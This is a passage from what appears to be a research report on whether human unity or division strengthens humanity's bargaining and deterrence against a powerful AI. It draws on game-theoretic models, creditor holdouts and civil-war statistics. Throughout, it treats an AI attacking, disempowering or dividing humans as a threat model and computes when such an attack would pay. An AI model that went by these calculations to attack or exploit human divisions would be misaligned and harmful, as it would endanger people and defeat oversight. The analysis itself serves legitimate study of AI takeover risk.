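| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein reject a contract in which both sides agree not to fight, because no court could enforce it. If an AI broke the contract by destroying humanity, no humans would be left to sue. They also doubt that giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted would be enough. Respecting that right would cost people money, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

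They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A company might buy a cancer cure from an AI in exchange for computing power, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. With enough such trades, continued peace would be worth more to each side than what it could seize in a war. Each side would then do best to stay peaceful if it expected the other to do the same, though it would still do best to attack if it expected an attack.

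Contracts between people and AIs are a promising way around human disunity, because each contract binds only the people who sign it, and no delegation has to speak for humanity. But lawmakers still have to create the legal rights these contracts depend on and leave them in place, and a court in one country can't restrain another country's army. Salib and Goldstein say their model is mainly about decisions below the national level, "where ordinary law has bite".

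Salib and Goldstein's model, like Goldstein's model of war, has a single human player. They admit this is a simplification, but add that treating AIs as one player may not be one, since millions of copies with the same goals might act together. In practice, the first such AI would face a particular company and a particular government, whose interests differ from each other's and from everyone else's.

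Salib and Goldstein note that a company that replaces a misaligned AI with a better one keeps the profit, while the risk that the AI retaliates falls mostly on other people. Suppose the replacement is worth $1 billion to the company, and the expected damage from retaliation is $50 billion, of which the company would bear $100 million. A united humanity would leave the AI alone, but the company would shut it down for an expected gain of $900 million. Under present law, the AI would be the company's property, and the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted, so people who had no part in the decision could be drawn into the conflict.

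A company may also have reasons for restraint that humanity as a whole lacks. If it shuts down its best system, a competitor may overtake it. The AI also has less to gain from attacking a company whose hardware and engineers it still needs.

Adding more human players makes peace harder, but how much harder depends on the value of trade. Suppose trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If the AI expects a human attack with probability *q*, ignoring humans is worth 6,000(1 − *q*) to it and attacking them is worth 5,000 − 4,000*q*, so it prefers peace only if *q* is below 0.5. A single government with a 5 percent chance of attacking keeps *q* well below that threshold, but fourteen factions that each have an independent 5 percent chance raise it to about 0.51, and the AI attacks.

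If peace with trade were worth 20,000 instead, the AI would tolerate any *q* below about 0.94 and would attack only if there were at least 55 such factions. The example overstates the danger by assuming that any one faction could do as much damage as all of humanity, but understates it by ignoring the chance that one attack would set off others. Still, an AI with enough to gain from trade might accept a good deal of human disorder.

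Trade would also give some people a reason to defend the peace. Companies and patients who depended on an AI's products would oppose a government that wanted to attack it. A faction that bought nothing from the AI would have less to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something worth selling for longer than many others think, even after AIs outperform them at every task. They accept that the rights would do little good if people no longer had anything worth selling.

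## Mathematical models of several bargainers on one side

Having something to sell gives people power over an AI only if the AI can't get the same thing from somebody else. Suppose an AI needs chips and two countries can make them. Each country worries that the other will accept less, so the AI can pay very little. If the AI instead needs chips from one country and electricity from the other, either country can halt its work by refusing, and each can ask a high price.

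Division among humans lowers every faction's share when the AI can deal with one faction in place of another, but it can raise their combined share when the AI needs all of them. Economists have modeled both cases, mostly for unions and creditors, and only a few of their models involve AI.

### When one supplier can replace another

Mohseni models humans and an AI dividing one unit of resources, where the AI can choose its suppliers. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation.

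An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because that is the fraction of its output that they add. If *θ* is 0.6, the AI would rather work alone than give up more than 0.4. The share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI depends on how much more productive AI has made the resources they keep. In Mohseni's calculations, people need a third of the resources if each unit has become three times as productive in their hands, and a tenth if ten times as productive. With *θ* at 0.6 and a threefold increase, any share between about 0.33 and 0.4 would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other.

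Division among humans can take this gain away. In Mohseni's Proposition 8, several identical groups can each supply an input the AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI deals with the group that asks for the least. The losing groups get only their disagreement point, the payoff they would have had without a deal. If the winner gets more than that, any loser could do better by asking for slightly less than the winner did. This undercutting stops only when the winner gets no more than its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the input.

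Groups do slightly better if they would get different amounts without a deal. If three groups would get 10, 12 and 20, the group with 10 can ask for almost 12 before the next one undercuts it. Groups can also avoid undercutting each other by forming a coalition that controls the input jointly, so in this case unity clearly helps humans.

Competition between AIs would have the opposite effect. Mohseni finds that if two or more AIs bid for a human population that can work with only one of them, the winner has to offer people the full 1 − *θ*. But copies of one model, or models that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party.

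Mohseni also computes an example in which 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until *θ* reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. By the time *θ* reaches 0.5, everyone else is better off than before AI only if the AI cares about them a great deal. But Mohseni assumed that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a conflict. When they have the same bargaining power and potential losses as the elite, they don't need the AI to care about them at a *θ* of 0.5 either. So the example shows how much unequal leverage would matter, but it doesn't show that controlling computing would create that leverage.

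### Leverage from the power to do harm

Mohseni measures people's power to hurt the AI with *γ* (gamma), the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose in a conflict. By Proposition 1(ii), the AI will then give up almost 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Once it no longer needs people, only *γ* is left. People can then stay as well off as before AI only if *γ* exceeds the share of output they need, which is a third if their resources have become three times as productive and a tenth if they have become ten times as productive.

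The proposition about interchangeable groups covers only what people supply. Mohseni sets *γ* to zero there and doesn't consider several groups that could each attack. An AI can't protect itself from one country's missiles by making peace with another country, so it might need only one of its possible suppliers but have to satisfy all of its possible attackers. Division among humans would then reduce what the AI has to offer for their labour and increase what it has to offer to prevent attacks.

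### Groups that fight separately

An AI doesn't have to make concessions to groups that it can easily defeat. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a political struggle between people who want to restrict AI and people who want it to replace human workers. Both sides are human, but the same mathematics could describe a human coalition fighting an AI.

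The first side has *m* parts and the second has *n*, and the second side's total strength is *s* times the first's. They fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side, and the first side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). The first side wins the war once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Splitting into more parts therefore lets a side survive more defeats, but it also makes each part weaker.

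The next table applies their formula to a human side that faces a single united opponent.

| Opponent's strength relative to humans | Humans united | Two parts | Three parts | Five parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fifth | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Double | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Against a weak opponent, a little division helps because humans can lose a battle or two and still win overall. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent, and that the chance of winning falls towards zero as humanity splits into more parts.

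This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parts never help each other, but countries with separate governments can still send their armies to the same battle. The model also does not include settlement or the cost of fighting, so it applies only to the question of who would win.

Park and Tegmark also use the model to explain why people might not unite even when they should. Every member has to agree, and each has to give something up in advance. If two groups face an opponent twice as strong as they are, uniting raises their chance of winning from 0.24 to 0.33, so each will agree only if it gives up less than about a tenth of what victory is worth to it. If the opponent is twenty times as strong, uniting raises their chance only from about 0.025 to 0.048, and neither group will give up more than about 2 percent. People who think the opponent is harmless also see little reason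 to give anything up. So people may be least willing to unite against the kind of opponent that makes unity most important.

In a model by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel, described on the blog Duck of Minerva, a conqueror demands tribute from groups that can work, resist or fight each other. Groups that fight each other resist less, so the conqueror can take a larger share of what they produce, but they also produce less. The lost production usually outweighs the larger share, so the conqueror would normally prefer a united population. If the population is already divided, the conqueror does best to turn the groups against each other.

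Kenkel's exception is a place with abundant natural resources and unproductive workers, where infighting destroys little that the conqueror wants. An AI that wanted land and energy but had little use for human labour would be in the same position as this conqueror.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three people can share a dollar only if they all agree, and otherwise get nothing. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their shares, so each gets a third. Now suppose two of them merge and bargain as one. The product is then largest when each party gets half, so the pair get half a dollar in total instead of the two thirds they would have gotten separately.

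In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi pointed out a paradox that gives the simplest mathematical argument that disunity could help humans. If an AI needs the consent of *n* human factions, and every party counts equally, the humans together get *n*/(*n* + 1) of the gain from avoiding war.

In the earlier example, where the bargaining range ran from a human share of 0.08 to 0.28, a united humanity would get 0.18, two factions would get a combined share of about 0.21, and nine would get a combined 0.26. In this model, division changes how the two sides share the bargaining range, but not the range itself.

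Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses an explanation that the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues proposed. When people merge, they give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. Vidal-Puga makes this idea precise with a bargaining procedure in two stages:

1. Somebody chosen at random from each coalition proposes a division to the other members.
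2. If the members of every coalition agree, chance selects one coalition's proposal, and the other coalitions accept or reject it. After a rejection, either the talks start again or the coalition that made the proposal has to leave.

Merging reduces two people's share if every coalition has the same chance of making the final proposal, because together they have one chance instead of two. Vidal-Puga makes a coalition's chance proportional to its size. Under this rule, the pair in the dollar example keep their two thirds after they merge.

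Vidal-Puga also analyses a three-person economy in which the parties can earn something without a full agreement. Two of them can get 1 each on their own, and all three can produce about 5.19 together. When the two bargain separately, each can expect about 1.135. Merging under the older rule lowers this slightly, to about 1.125 each. Merging while keeping their rights to talk raises it slightly, to about 1.167 each.

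The paradox only weakly supports disunity. Humans gain in the dollar example because each new faction counts as much as the AI does, and the AI has no obvious reason to accept that. If that rule held, people could keep raising their share by splitting into more factions. A faction can strengthen the human position only if its refusal would leave the AI worse off.

The paradox also requires that nothing happens unless everybody agrees. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in that situation but can in others. They show in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* that two parties who negotiate in separate markets, such as cable companies negotiating with broadcasters in different areas, can sometimes gain by merging. Two governments that each had their own business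 with an AI might gain in the same way. Laboratory results don't clearly support the paradox. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, bargaining jointly made no significant difference to the pair's payoffs, though it lowered the third player's.

### Unions and the pattern of threats

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, find that two groups of workers do better with a joint union if the firm can use one group in place of the other. If each group makes the other more useful, as pilots and mechanics do, they do better with separate unions.

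A standard formula, the Shapley value, gives the same pattern. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the firm and the two groups could come together. Suppose the firm earns 100 with both groups and nothing if it has neither.

| Firm's earnings with only one group | Two separate unions get, in total | One joint union gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
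| 0 | 67 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 33 | 50 |

The firm in the top row needs both groups, and the workers' total is the same two thirds as in Harsanyi's paradox. The firm in the bottom row needs only one, so the groups weaken each other. (They would get nothing at all if they undercut each other as Mohseni's suppliers do.)

The same figures can describe an AI that pays two human factions not to attack. Let 100 be the damage the AI avoids by making peace with both. If either faction could do all the damage alone, peace with only one is worth nothing to the AI, and the two factions' payments total 67. If each could do half the damage, peace with one is worth 50, and negotiating together makes no difference to their total.

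Now suppose an attack would succeed only if both factions took part, perhaps because one has the weapons and the other knows where the AI's data centers are. The AI is then completely protected if it makes peace with either faction. The factions can expect only 33 in total, and each must worry that the other will settle first.

So we can infer little from the number of factions unless we know what each could do alone. Disunity helps most if many groups can each do very serious harm, and it hurts if they can do serious harm only together. Both cases probably exist today. A nuclear-armed state could do enormous damage without help, while a worldwide shutdown of computing would need many governments and companies to cooperate.

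### Creditors who refuse to settle

Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, consider a company that might default on its debts even though it has the money to pay. If it owes everything to one bank, it can expect to negotiate easier terms. Several creditors are harder to satisfy, so the company has less reason to default. But if the company defaults because it has no money, creditors who can't agree may destroy a business worth saving.

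An AI that could keep a settlement but was tempted to break it might hesitate if many human factions would have to forgive the violation. But this could also make accidental violations, such as damage by a malfunctioning copy of the AI, harder to resolve. A single government might accept an apology and compensation, but some of twenty factions might not.

A debtor can also exploit its creditors' division. Hege and Mellabarral model this in *Collateral Renegotiation and the Value of Diffusely Held Debt*, where a company offers creditors new debt backed by particular assets in exchange for their old claims. Any creditor who refuses risks having nothing left to claim, so creditors can accept offers that are bad for them as a group. An AI could similarly promise protected territory or computing power to the governments that sign first. Even so, Hege and Mellabarral conclude that a company with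 many small creditors can borrow more, so being hard to negotiate with still has some value.

Argentina's default in 2001 is the best-known real case. Cruces and Samples (2016), in *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"*, report that the country had more than half a million bondholders and 150 different bonds under the laws of eight jurisdictions. In 2005 Argentina offered them new bonds worth 73 percent less than their claims, compared with an average loss of 37 percent in other countries' restructurings. Holders of about 76 percent of the debt accepted, and a second offer in 2010 raised the share to 93 percent. The holders of about $6 billion in bonds accepted neither offer, and hedge funds led the lawsuits over those bonds.

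For years the holdouts had little power. Argentina paid the creditors who had settled and ignored the rest, who won judgments in New York but could find almost nothing to seize. Then the New York courts barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had settled unless it also paid the plaintiffs in full. When the order took effect in 2014, Argentina defaulted again. The order also shut the country out of international credit markets, according to Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update* (2016).

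The court order meant that Argentina needed the consent of holdouts it could previously ignore. DW's *Argentina strikes deal with hedge funds* (2016) reports that four funds then agreed to take $4.65 billion, 75 percent of their claims. Argentina paid them that April.

How much the holdouts gained depends on how one counts the delay. Cruces and Samples studied the seven bonds with the largest share of holdouts. By the end of 2015, interest had raised claims on those bonds to between $256 and $419 for each $100 of original debt, depending on when a court had ruled. Three quarters of that is $192 to $314. A creditor who took the 2005 offer received new bonds then worth $37 for each $100.

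But those new bonds did very well. A creditor who reinvested the income from them in more of the same bonds would have had $133 by late 2015, or $99 by putting the income into US Treasury bills. Refusing $37 in 2005 and collecting $192 in 2016 works out at about 16 percent a year. Accepting the offer and reinvesting returned about 13 percent. Holding out still paid better, and much better for creditors with late judgments, but most of the apparent fivefold gain was a reward for waiting. (The four funds may have owned a different mix of bonds, and hedge funds that bought old bonds cheaply made far larger profits.)

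The benefit to creditors as a group was smaller still. If 93 percent of them ended up with $133 and 7 percent with $192 to $314, the average was between $137 and $146. That is only 3 to 10 percent more than if everyone had accepted, and the estimate is probably too high, because many holdouts settled for less than the four funds did. Nobody knows what a united committee of creditors would have got in 2005, but it might have won much better terms for all of them, because Argentina's offer was much harsher than usual.

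The holdouts' court order also stopped payments to the creditors who had settled. A human faction that kept fighting could similarly harm other humans by giving the AI a reason to withhold what it had promised them.

A debtor that settles with one group of holdouts can still face claims from others. Guthrie (2026), in *Duane Morris and Quinn Emanuel Secure Settlements for Holdouts*, reports that Argentina was still settling with its last holdouts in July 2026. One fund received $67 million on a claim of more than $94 million, or about 71 percent. It had waited ten years longer than the four large funds but didn't get a higher proportion of its claim.

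*Collective Hold-Up*, by Iaryczower and Oliveros, models one party negotiating with the members of a group in turn. In the model, strengthening the members' bargaining position can cause so much wasteful delay that they end up worse off. In severe cases, they would prefer the other party to have most of the bargaining power. Delay could be especially harmful to humans if the AI grew stronger while it negotiated with one faction after another.

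Argentina's holdout creditors depended on a court that could block payments and that Argentina couldn't overrule. Argentina also couldn't get rid of its creditors. Human factions would have to threaten damage that an AI couldn't prevent, so that it needed their consent.

### Weighing resistance against breaches

A bondholder who has accepted a settlement can do little to the debtor afterwards, but a human faction could accept its share of a settlement and still attack the AI. The following illustrative model, invented for this report, adds this possibility.

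Suppose an AI is sure to win a war against humans and values complete control of the world's resources at 1. If it attacks, humans resist with probability *r*, and resistance reduces its payoff by *C*, so its expected payoff is 1 − *rC*. If it settles, it gives humans a share *x*. Somebody breaches the settlement with probability *b*, and a breach reduces the AI's payoff by *L*, so its expected payoff is 1 − *x* − *bL*. The AI prefers to settle as long as *x* is less than *rC* − *bL*. Humans can't get more than this, and they might get less.

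Let *C* be 0.3 and *L* be 0.2. A single human authority resists with probability only 0.1, because it would rather surrender than suffer further, and breaches a settlement with probability 0.05. It can hold at most 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02.

If twenty factions replace it, each with the same odds and deciding independently, and any one of them could do the full damage, the chance that at least one resists is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The chance that at least one breaches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Humans can then hold about 0.135, nearly seven times as much as before.

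If the AI loses 0.4 instead of 0.2 from a breach, a united humanity can hold 0.01 and the twenty factions only about 0.007. The ranking reverses once *L* rises above about 0.39.

| Factions | Chance of resistance | Chance of breach | Human maximum if *L* = 0.2 | Human maximum if *L* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.078 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
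| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.99 | 0.101 | no settlement |

Adding factions helps at first and then hurts. With twenty factions, resistance is already likely, so adding more mostly raises the risk of a breach. Under these odds, the best number of factions is about twenty-one if *L* is 0.2 and about eight if *L* is 0.4.

Much of the benefit disappears if the factions are weaker. If each of the twenty can do only a twentieth of the damage, the AI expects the same total harm from resistance and from breaches as it would from one authority, so humans can hold 0.02 or 0.01, the same as if they were united. The same is true of two factions that could each do half the damage. Most human groups could do much less harm than a major state, so counting every militia as a full faction would greatly exaggerate the benefit of division.

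The twenty factions' advantage also depends on the assumption that a united government probably wouldn't fight. If that government resisted with probability 0.5, it could hold 0.14 at the lower value of *L*, slightly more than the twenty factions. If it were certain to resist and could prevent every breach, it could hold the full 0.3. In this model, humans therefore do best under a single authority whose threats and promises the AI believes.

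Whether the factions act independently matters as much as how many there are. Suppose breaches stay independent, but an attack by the AI frightens all twenty factions into making the same choice, so that the chance of any resistance is only 0.1. The AI then expects to lose 0.03 if it attacks and 0.13 to breaches if it settles, so it attacks. If the factions resist independently, but an effective treaty organization keeps the chance of any breach at 0.05, humans can hold about 0.25. Humans would gain most if they could police a peace together while each faction decided for itself whether to resist an attack.

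## Statistics on divided movements bargaining with governments

Political scientists have decades of records on how governments bargain with divided opponents, but nobody can yet observe how a powerful AI does. The most useful records concern self-determination movements, which seek more self-rule for a people such as the Québécois, the Kurds or the Tamils. Their demands range from schooling in their own language to full independence.

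A government is usually much stronger than a movement it bargains with, but the movement can still hurt it with strikes, protests or war, and the two may bargain for generations. Many movements consist of several organizations that can't give each other orders. In the Papuan movement in Indonesia, for example, some organizations seek independence and others seek limited autonomy. Kathleen Cunningham's *Choosing Tactics* (2023) reports that about 44 percent of self-determination movements have fought a civil war, although in more than half of the years in her data the organizations only stated their demands.

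### More concessions, but less peace for each one

Kathleen Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, examined whether governments exploit divisions among separatists and give nothing, or make concessions. She collected new data on the internal structure of movements and the concessions they received. Divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than unitary ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive them. But concessions to unitary movements seemed to settle disputes more effectively.

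Her 2023 article gives an idea of the first effect's size. It covers 138 movements in 77 countries from 1960 to 2005, with one observation per movement per year. A concession is any grant of greater power or rights related to the group's identity. Examples include Norway's creation of a Saami parliament and the tax and security powers that the Comoros granted the island of Anjouan in 2003. Governments made concessions in 189 of the observations.

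In that article Cunningham measures division by the logarithm of the number of organizations, so going from one to two counts as much as going from five to ten. The baseline chance of a concession in any year is a little over 3.5 percent. The coefficient on division is 0.361, controlling for the movement's tactics, its demands for independence, and the country's wealth and democracy. Doubling the number of organizations therefore raises the odds of a concession by about 28 percent (2^0.361 ≈ 1.28). Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 54 percent.

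The next table applies this estimate to a movement that has a 3.5 percent chance when it consists of one organization. For simplicity, it treats each year as independent of the others.

| Organizations | Chance of a concession in one year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 47% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 55% |

This effect is moderate, and Cunningham puts it at about half that of nonviolent action, such as sit-ins and boycotts, which more than doubled a movement's chances in the following year. The article isn't an independent replication of the 2011 result, since the same researcher built it on much of the same data. It also includes the number of organizations only as one of its control variables.

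In a short account of her research that Zeringue (2015) published, she gives two reasons why a government would concede more to a divided movement. Independent factions leave the government unsure what the movement would settle for, and a concession helps it find out. A concession also strengthens the moderates.

Suppose one organization wants schools in its own language, another wants a regional parliament and a third wants independence. The government grants the schools. The first organization stops campaigning, and the government has learned something about the other two while conceding little. If a single organization spoke for all three groups of supporters, it could refuse the schools and hold out for the parliament.

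On this account, governments concede to divided movements because small concessions can satisfy the moderates. Schelling's explanation is instead that uncontrollable factions make resistance more believable. The statistics don't distinguish well between these explanations. Cunningham notes that the number of organizations may also reflect how much pressure the movement can put on the state.

The example also suggests why these concessions settle less of the dispute. Two of the three organizations still want more, and the one that accepted can't stop them. *Understanding fragmentation in conflict and its impact on prospects for peace* (Cunningham 2016) reports that governments facing divided opponents often make a series of limited concessions, sometimes while continuing to fight. In Burundi, small factions of the main rebel groups signed ceasefires years before the main factions did. In India,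 the leader of the Mizo rebels publicly committed to peace in 1976, but his own soldiers essentially forced him to back out.

### More civil wars

More divided movements receive more concessions, but they also fight more. Kathleen Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) finds that they are much more likely to enter a civil war, and much more likely to be in one in any given year. She explains this with the same two problems Fearon used to explain wars between states. The government finds it harder to learn what a divided movement will accept, and harder to trust the movement to keep a deal.

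*Understanding strategic choice* (Cunningham, 2013) compares civil war with conventional politics, such as running in elections. It finds that war is more likely when groups are internally fragmented, and also when they are larger, shut out of political power or economically discriminated against.

Some of the violence comes from competition inside the movement. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, counted factions in a sample of self-determination groups from 1960 to 2008. In groups with more competing factions, the factions more often attacked the state, each other and civilians of their own ethnicity. When a new faction appeared, the existing ones became violent to stay relevant.

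This weakens the argument that disunity makes a useful threat. In the game between North and East, the result depended on how much an AI could reduce its risk of attack by keeping a settlement. A faction that attacks because a rival has just attacked isn't responding to anything the AI did, so the AI can't reduce that risk by keeping the settlement.

*Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* (Kathleen Cunningham, 2014) reports that more divided groups are much more likely both to win accommodation and to end up at war with the state. It also finds that a moderate number of divisions within the government is best for accommodation without civil war. The equivalent in the AI scenario would be division among the AIs. This finding therefore doesn't show that the weaker side does best with a moderate number of factions, as humans did in the invented model of resistance and breaches.

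### Longer civil wars

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham argues that civil wars last longer when they have more veto players. A veto player is a party whose approval a settlement needs, because it can keep the war going if it refuses. He argues that with more veto players, fewer agreements will satisfy everyone, each party knows less about what the others want, the parties keep changing allies, and each has a reason to hold out for better terms.

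David Cunningham reports in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012) that a civil war is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years with four veto players as with two. In *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he attributes this to groups deliberately prolonging the fighting to get a better deal.

These results support one step in the case for disunity. An AI that expected thirteen years of fighting instead of three should be willing to concede more to avoid it. Governments that made concessions and so avoided a war wouldn't appear in a study of wars, so this study could miss some of the benefit of disunity.

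But agreements that everybody will accept are scarce before a war as well as during one, and Kathleen Cunningham's results suggest that this scarcity often prevents peace. The extra years of war also do great harm to the weaker side. David Cunningham reports in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* that, among more than 200 civil wars since 1945, those with more veto players caused more casualties, were more likely to involve genocide and were followed by shorter periods of peace.

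Causation may partly run the other way, since long wars give rebel groups time to split. In Chad, the rebel group FROLINAT began fighting the government in 1966 and was splitting into several groups by 1971. David Cunningham's monthly data partly address this problem, but a war that was hard to end for some other reason would still tend to gain more parties as it went on.

### The case for one dominant group

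In *The Structure of Success*, Peter Krause thinks the debate about unity has overlooked how power is distributed among a movement's groups. He calls a group significant if it is the strongest in its movement, or at least a third as strong as the strongest in members, money or seats in shared institutions. A movement with one significant group is hegemonic. A movement with several is united if they are all in one alliance and fragmented otherwise.

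The movements Krause calls "united" still count as disunited here, because the allied groups keep their own leaders and can act independently. A coalition of governments facing an AI would be united in this weak sense. Krause expects united movements to do little better than fragmented ones, and hegemonic movements to do best.

He tests this on seventeen Palestinian and Algerian campaigns. He counts winning a new state as a total success, gaining control of territory or new state-like institutions as a moderate success, gaining recognition by the United Nations as a limited success, and anything less as a failure. Eight of the ten Palestinian campaigns took place while the movement was fragmented, and all eight failed. The movement had limited success in 1974, when its main groups were allied, and moderate success from 1986 to 1996, when Fatah dominated it and signed the Oslo accords with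 Israel.

Part of the explanation is that weak groups can gain from attacks that hurt the whole movement. In 1965, Fatah was the weakest of four significant Palestinian groups. It began attacking Israel to stand out from its rivals and to draw them and the Arab states into a war. Krause thinks this helped start the disastrous Six-Day War of 1967. In such cases the attacker gains recruits, but the state often punishes the strongest group, either because it knows less about the small groups or because it just wants to be seen to respond. An AI might similarly retaliate against a government for what a militia did.

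Algeria is Krause's clearest example of a successful movement. The National Liberation Front (FLN) launched its revolt against France in 1954 as the weakest nationalist group, and used much of its strength against other Algerians. In the first two years it killed 6,352 Muslim civilians and 1,035 European ones. By 1958 it had absorbed or destroyed its serious rivals. Charles de Gaulle then looked for a Muslim "third force" that would accept less than full independence, but couldn't find one. The FLN had told its units to kill anybody who might serve as an alternative negotiator. Algeria became independent in 1962.

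The Algerian case counts against the idea that having no single authority protects the weaker side. France could negotiate only with the FLN, which helped the FLN because France had no other partner who would settle for less. An AI would be in a similar position if it couldn't get better terms from one chip supplier by threatening to turn to another.

The FLN could also keep a promise. When French settlers tried to wreck the peace by attacking Muslims, it held back for months before retaliating. Krause argues that it could do this because no rival was strong enough to gain from its restraint.

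Krause's later book, *Rebel Power*, extends the argument to the Zionist and Irish movements. According to a summary of the book by START, a research consortium that studies terrorism, weaker groups act as spoilers because they don't expect to hold office in the new state and would rather delay victory until they are stronger. A human faction that expected to get little from a settlement with an AI might break it for the same reason.

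Seventeen campaigns in two movements are a small sample, and the results depend heavily on how the campaigns are dated. Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, points out that Krause treats 1974 alone as a campaign. Over a longer period, the movement would count as fragmented, and its limited success would be evidence in favor of fragmentation.

He also questions whether Fatah dominated until 1996. Most accounts describe Hamas as a powerful rival by then, especially after Gulf states cut off funding to Fatah's umbrella organization in 1990. Israel signed the Oslo accords partly because it feared that Hamas's rise would leave it without a Palestinian partner. If so, Krause's best Palestinian result happened partly because the movement was dividing. This may be the best example in the literature of a radical faction improving the terms for a moderate one, though in September 1993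 Hamas also began attacks to undermine the accords.

The Afghan war against the Soviet Union is another problem for Krause's theory. He conceded this when a reader asked about the war in *Power, Violence, and the Outcomes of National and Insurgent Movements*, acknowledging that the insurgency had succeeded without a dominant group. He suggested that it may have won in spite of its divisions, and added that good yearly data on the power of each group didn't yet exist for most movements.

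### Two measures of success

Krause and Kathleen Cunningham disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different outcomes as success. In 1969 Canada gave French official status in response to demands from Quebec. Cunningham counts this as a concession, and so a success. It would be a failure on Krause's scale, since Quebec gained no territory, institutions or international recognition. Division could easily help a movement win concessions such as language laws while making it less likely to win a state.

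They also measure division differently. In *A Plague of Initials*, Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012) argue that division has three dimensions, which Kathleen Cunningham later described as the number of organizations, the strength of the institutions linking them, and the distribution of power among them. She uses the number in her statistics on concessions, while Krause uses the distribution of power. The Tamils in Sri Lanka had several organizations, so they count as divided by number, but the Tamil Tigers held the vast majority of the power. Humanity is divided on all three dimensions, with about 200 governments, weak common institutions and several great powers.

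In the same online article, Krause advises governments that want to prevent a movement from making progress to try to keep it fragmented, so that its factions waste their resources on each other. Krause says a government that mainly wants fewer attacks should instead prefer a single dominant opponent, even though that opponent will be better at extracting concessions. An AI that was more concerned about sabotage than about making concessions might therefore want humanity to unite.

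### Does division cause the concessions?

Governments can split their opponents, so some of the correlation may arise because government actions change the number of organizations. *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures* (Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham, 2016) finds that repression, accommodation and the turn to violence are all central to explaining why movements fragment. A concession can split a movement between those who would accept it and those who wouldn't. If the government was already planning further concessions, the split will then appear to have caused them. Concessions can come in a series, as Italy's to the South Tyroleans did between 1969 and 2001. The 2023 model partly corrects for this problem by including the time since the last concession.

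Repression probably biases the results in the opposite direction, making division look less useful than it is. A government that refuses to concede anything may jail a movement's leaders and back collaborators as rivals to them, which can also split the movement. But Kathleen Cunningham notes that repression can unite a movement that had no deep disagreements to begin with.

Democracy and wealth explain part of the correlation. People can found organizations more easily in free countries, which also concede more. Over a third of the 189 observations with concessions come from the West. When Cunningham controls for democracy, wealth and demands for independence, the coefficient on the number of organizations drops from 0.466 to 0.361. The model has no direct measure of how many people a movement represents, and a large population might well have both more organizations and more influence.

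This model also gives no support to the idea that militants improve the terms for moderates. Compared with movements that only made demands, those that used only nonviolent tactics had about 2.1 times the odds of a concession in the following year, and those that used only violence had about 1.9 times the odds. Movements that mixed violence and nonviolence had 1.08 times the odds, which isn't distinguishable from no effect. That estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from nearly half the odds to twice the odds. The mixed category also includes single organizations that did both, not just movements where some factions fought and others talked.

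Which movements a dataset includes may also affect the results. According to *Coverage of self-determination conflicts in CONIAS, Cunningham (2014), and SDM*, a page introducing a newer dataset, older sources leave out many movements and include too many highly mobilized and violent ones. A quiet movement with one organization is easy to overlook. If many such movements won concessions without a fight, division helps less than the older data suggest, and if most of them got nothing, it helps more.

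Even if division causes concessions, it may not leave a movement better off. In the table above, a movement with five organizations has a 6.1 percent chance of a concession each year, against 3.5 percent for a movement with one. The movement with one organization would gain as much on average if its concessions were worth about 1.7 times as much, but the model can't show whether they are, because it counts a new parliament and a small change in school policy as one concession each. Governments can also take concessions back. Sudan granted its southern region autonomy in 1972 and later revoked it, and South Sudan became independent only after another long war.

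Humans bargaining with an AI would want a permanent share of the world's resources and safety from attack, which is closer to independence than to a language law. Only a handful of the concessions in the data were secessions, and movements that had ever demanded independence had about a third lower odds of getting any concession.

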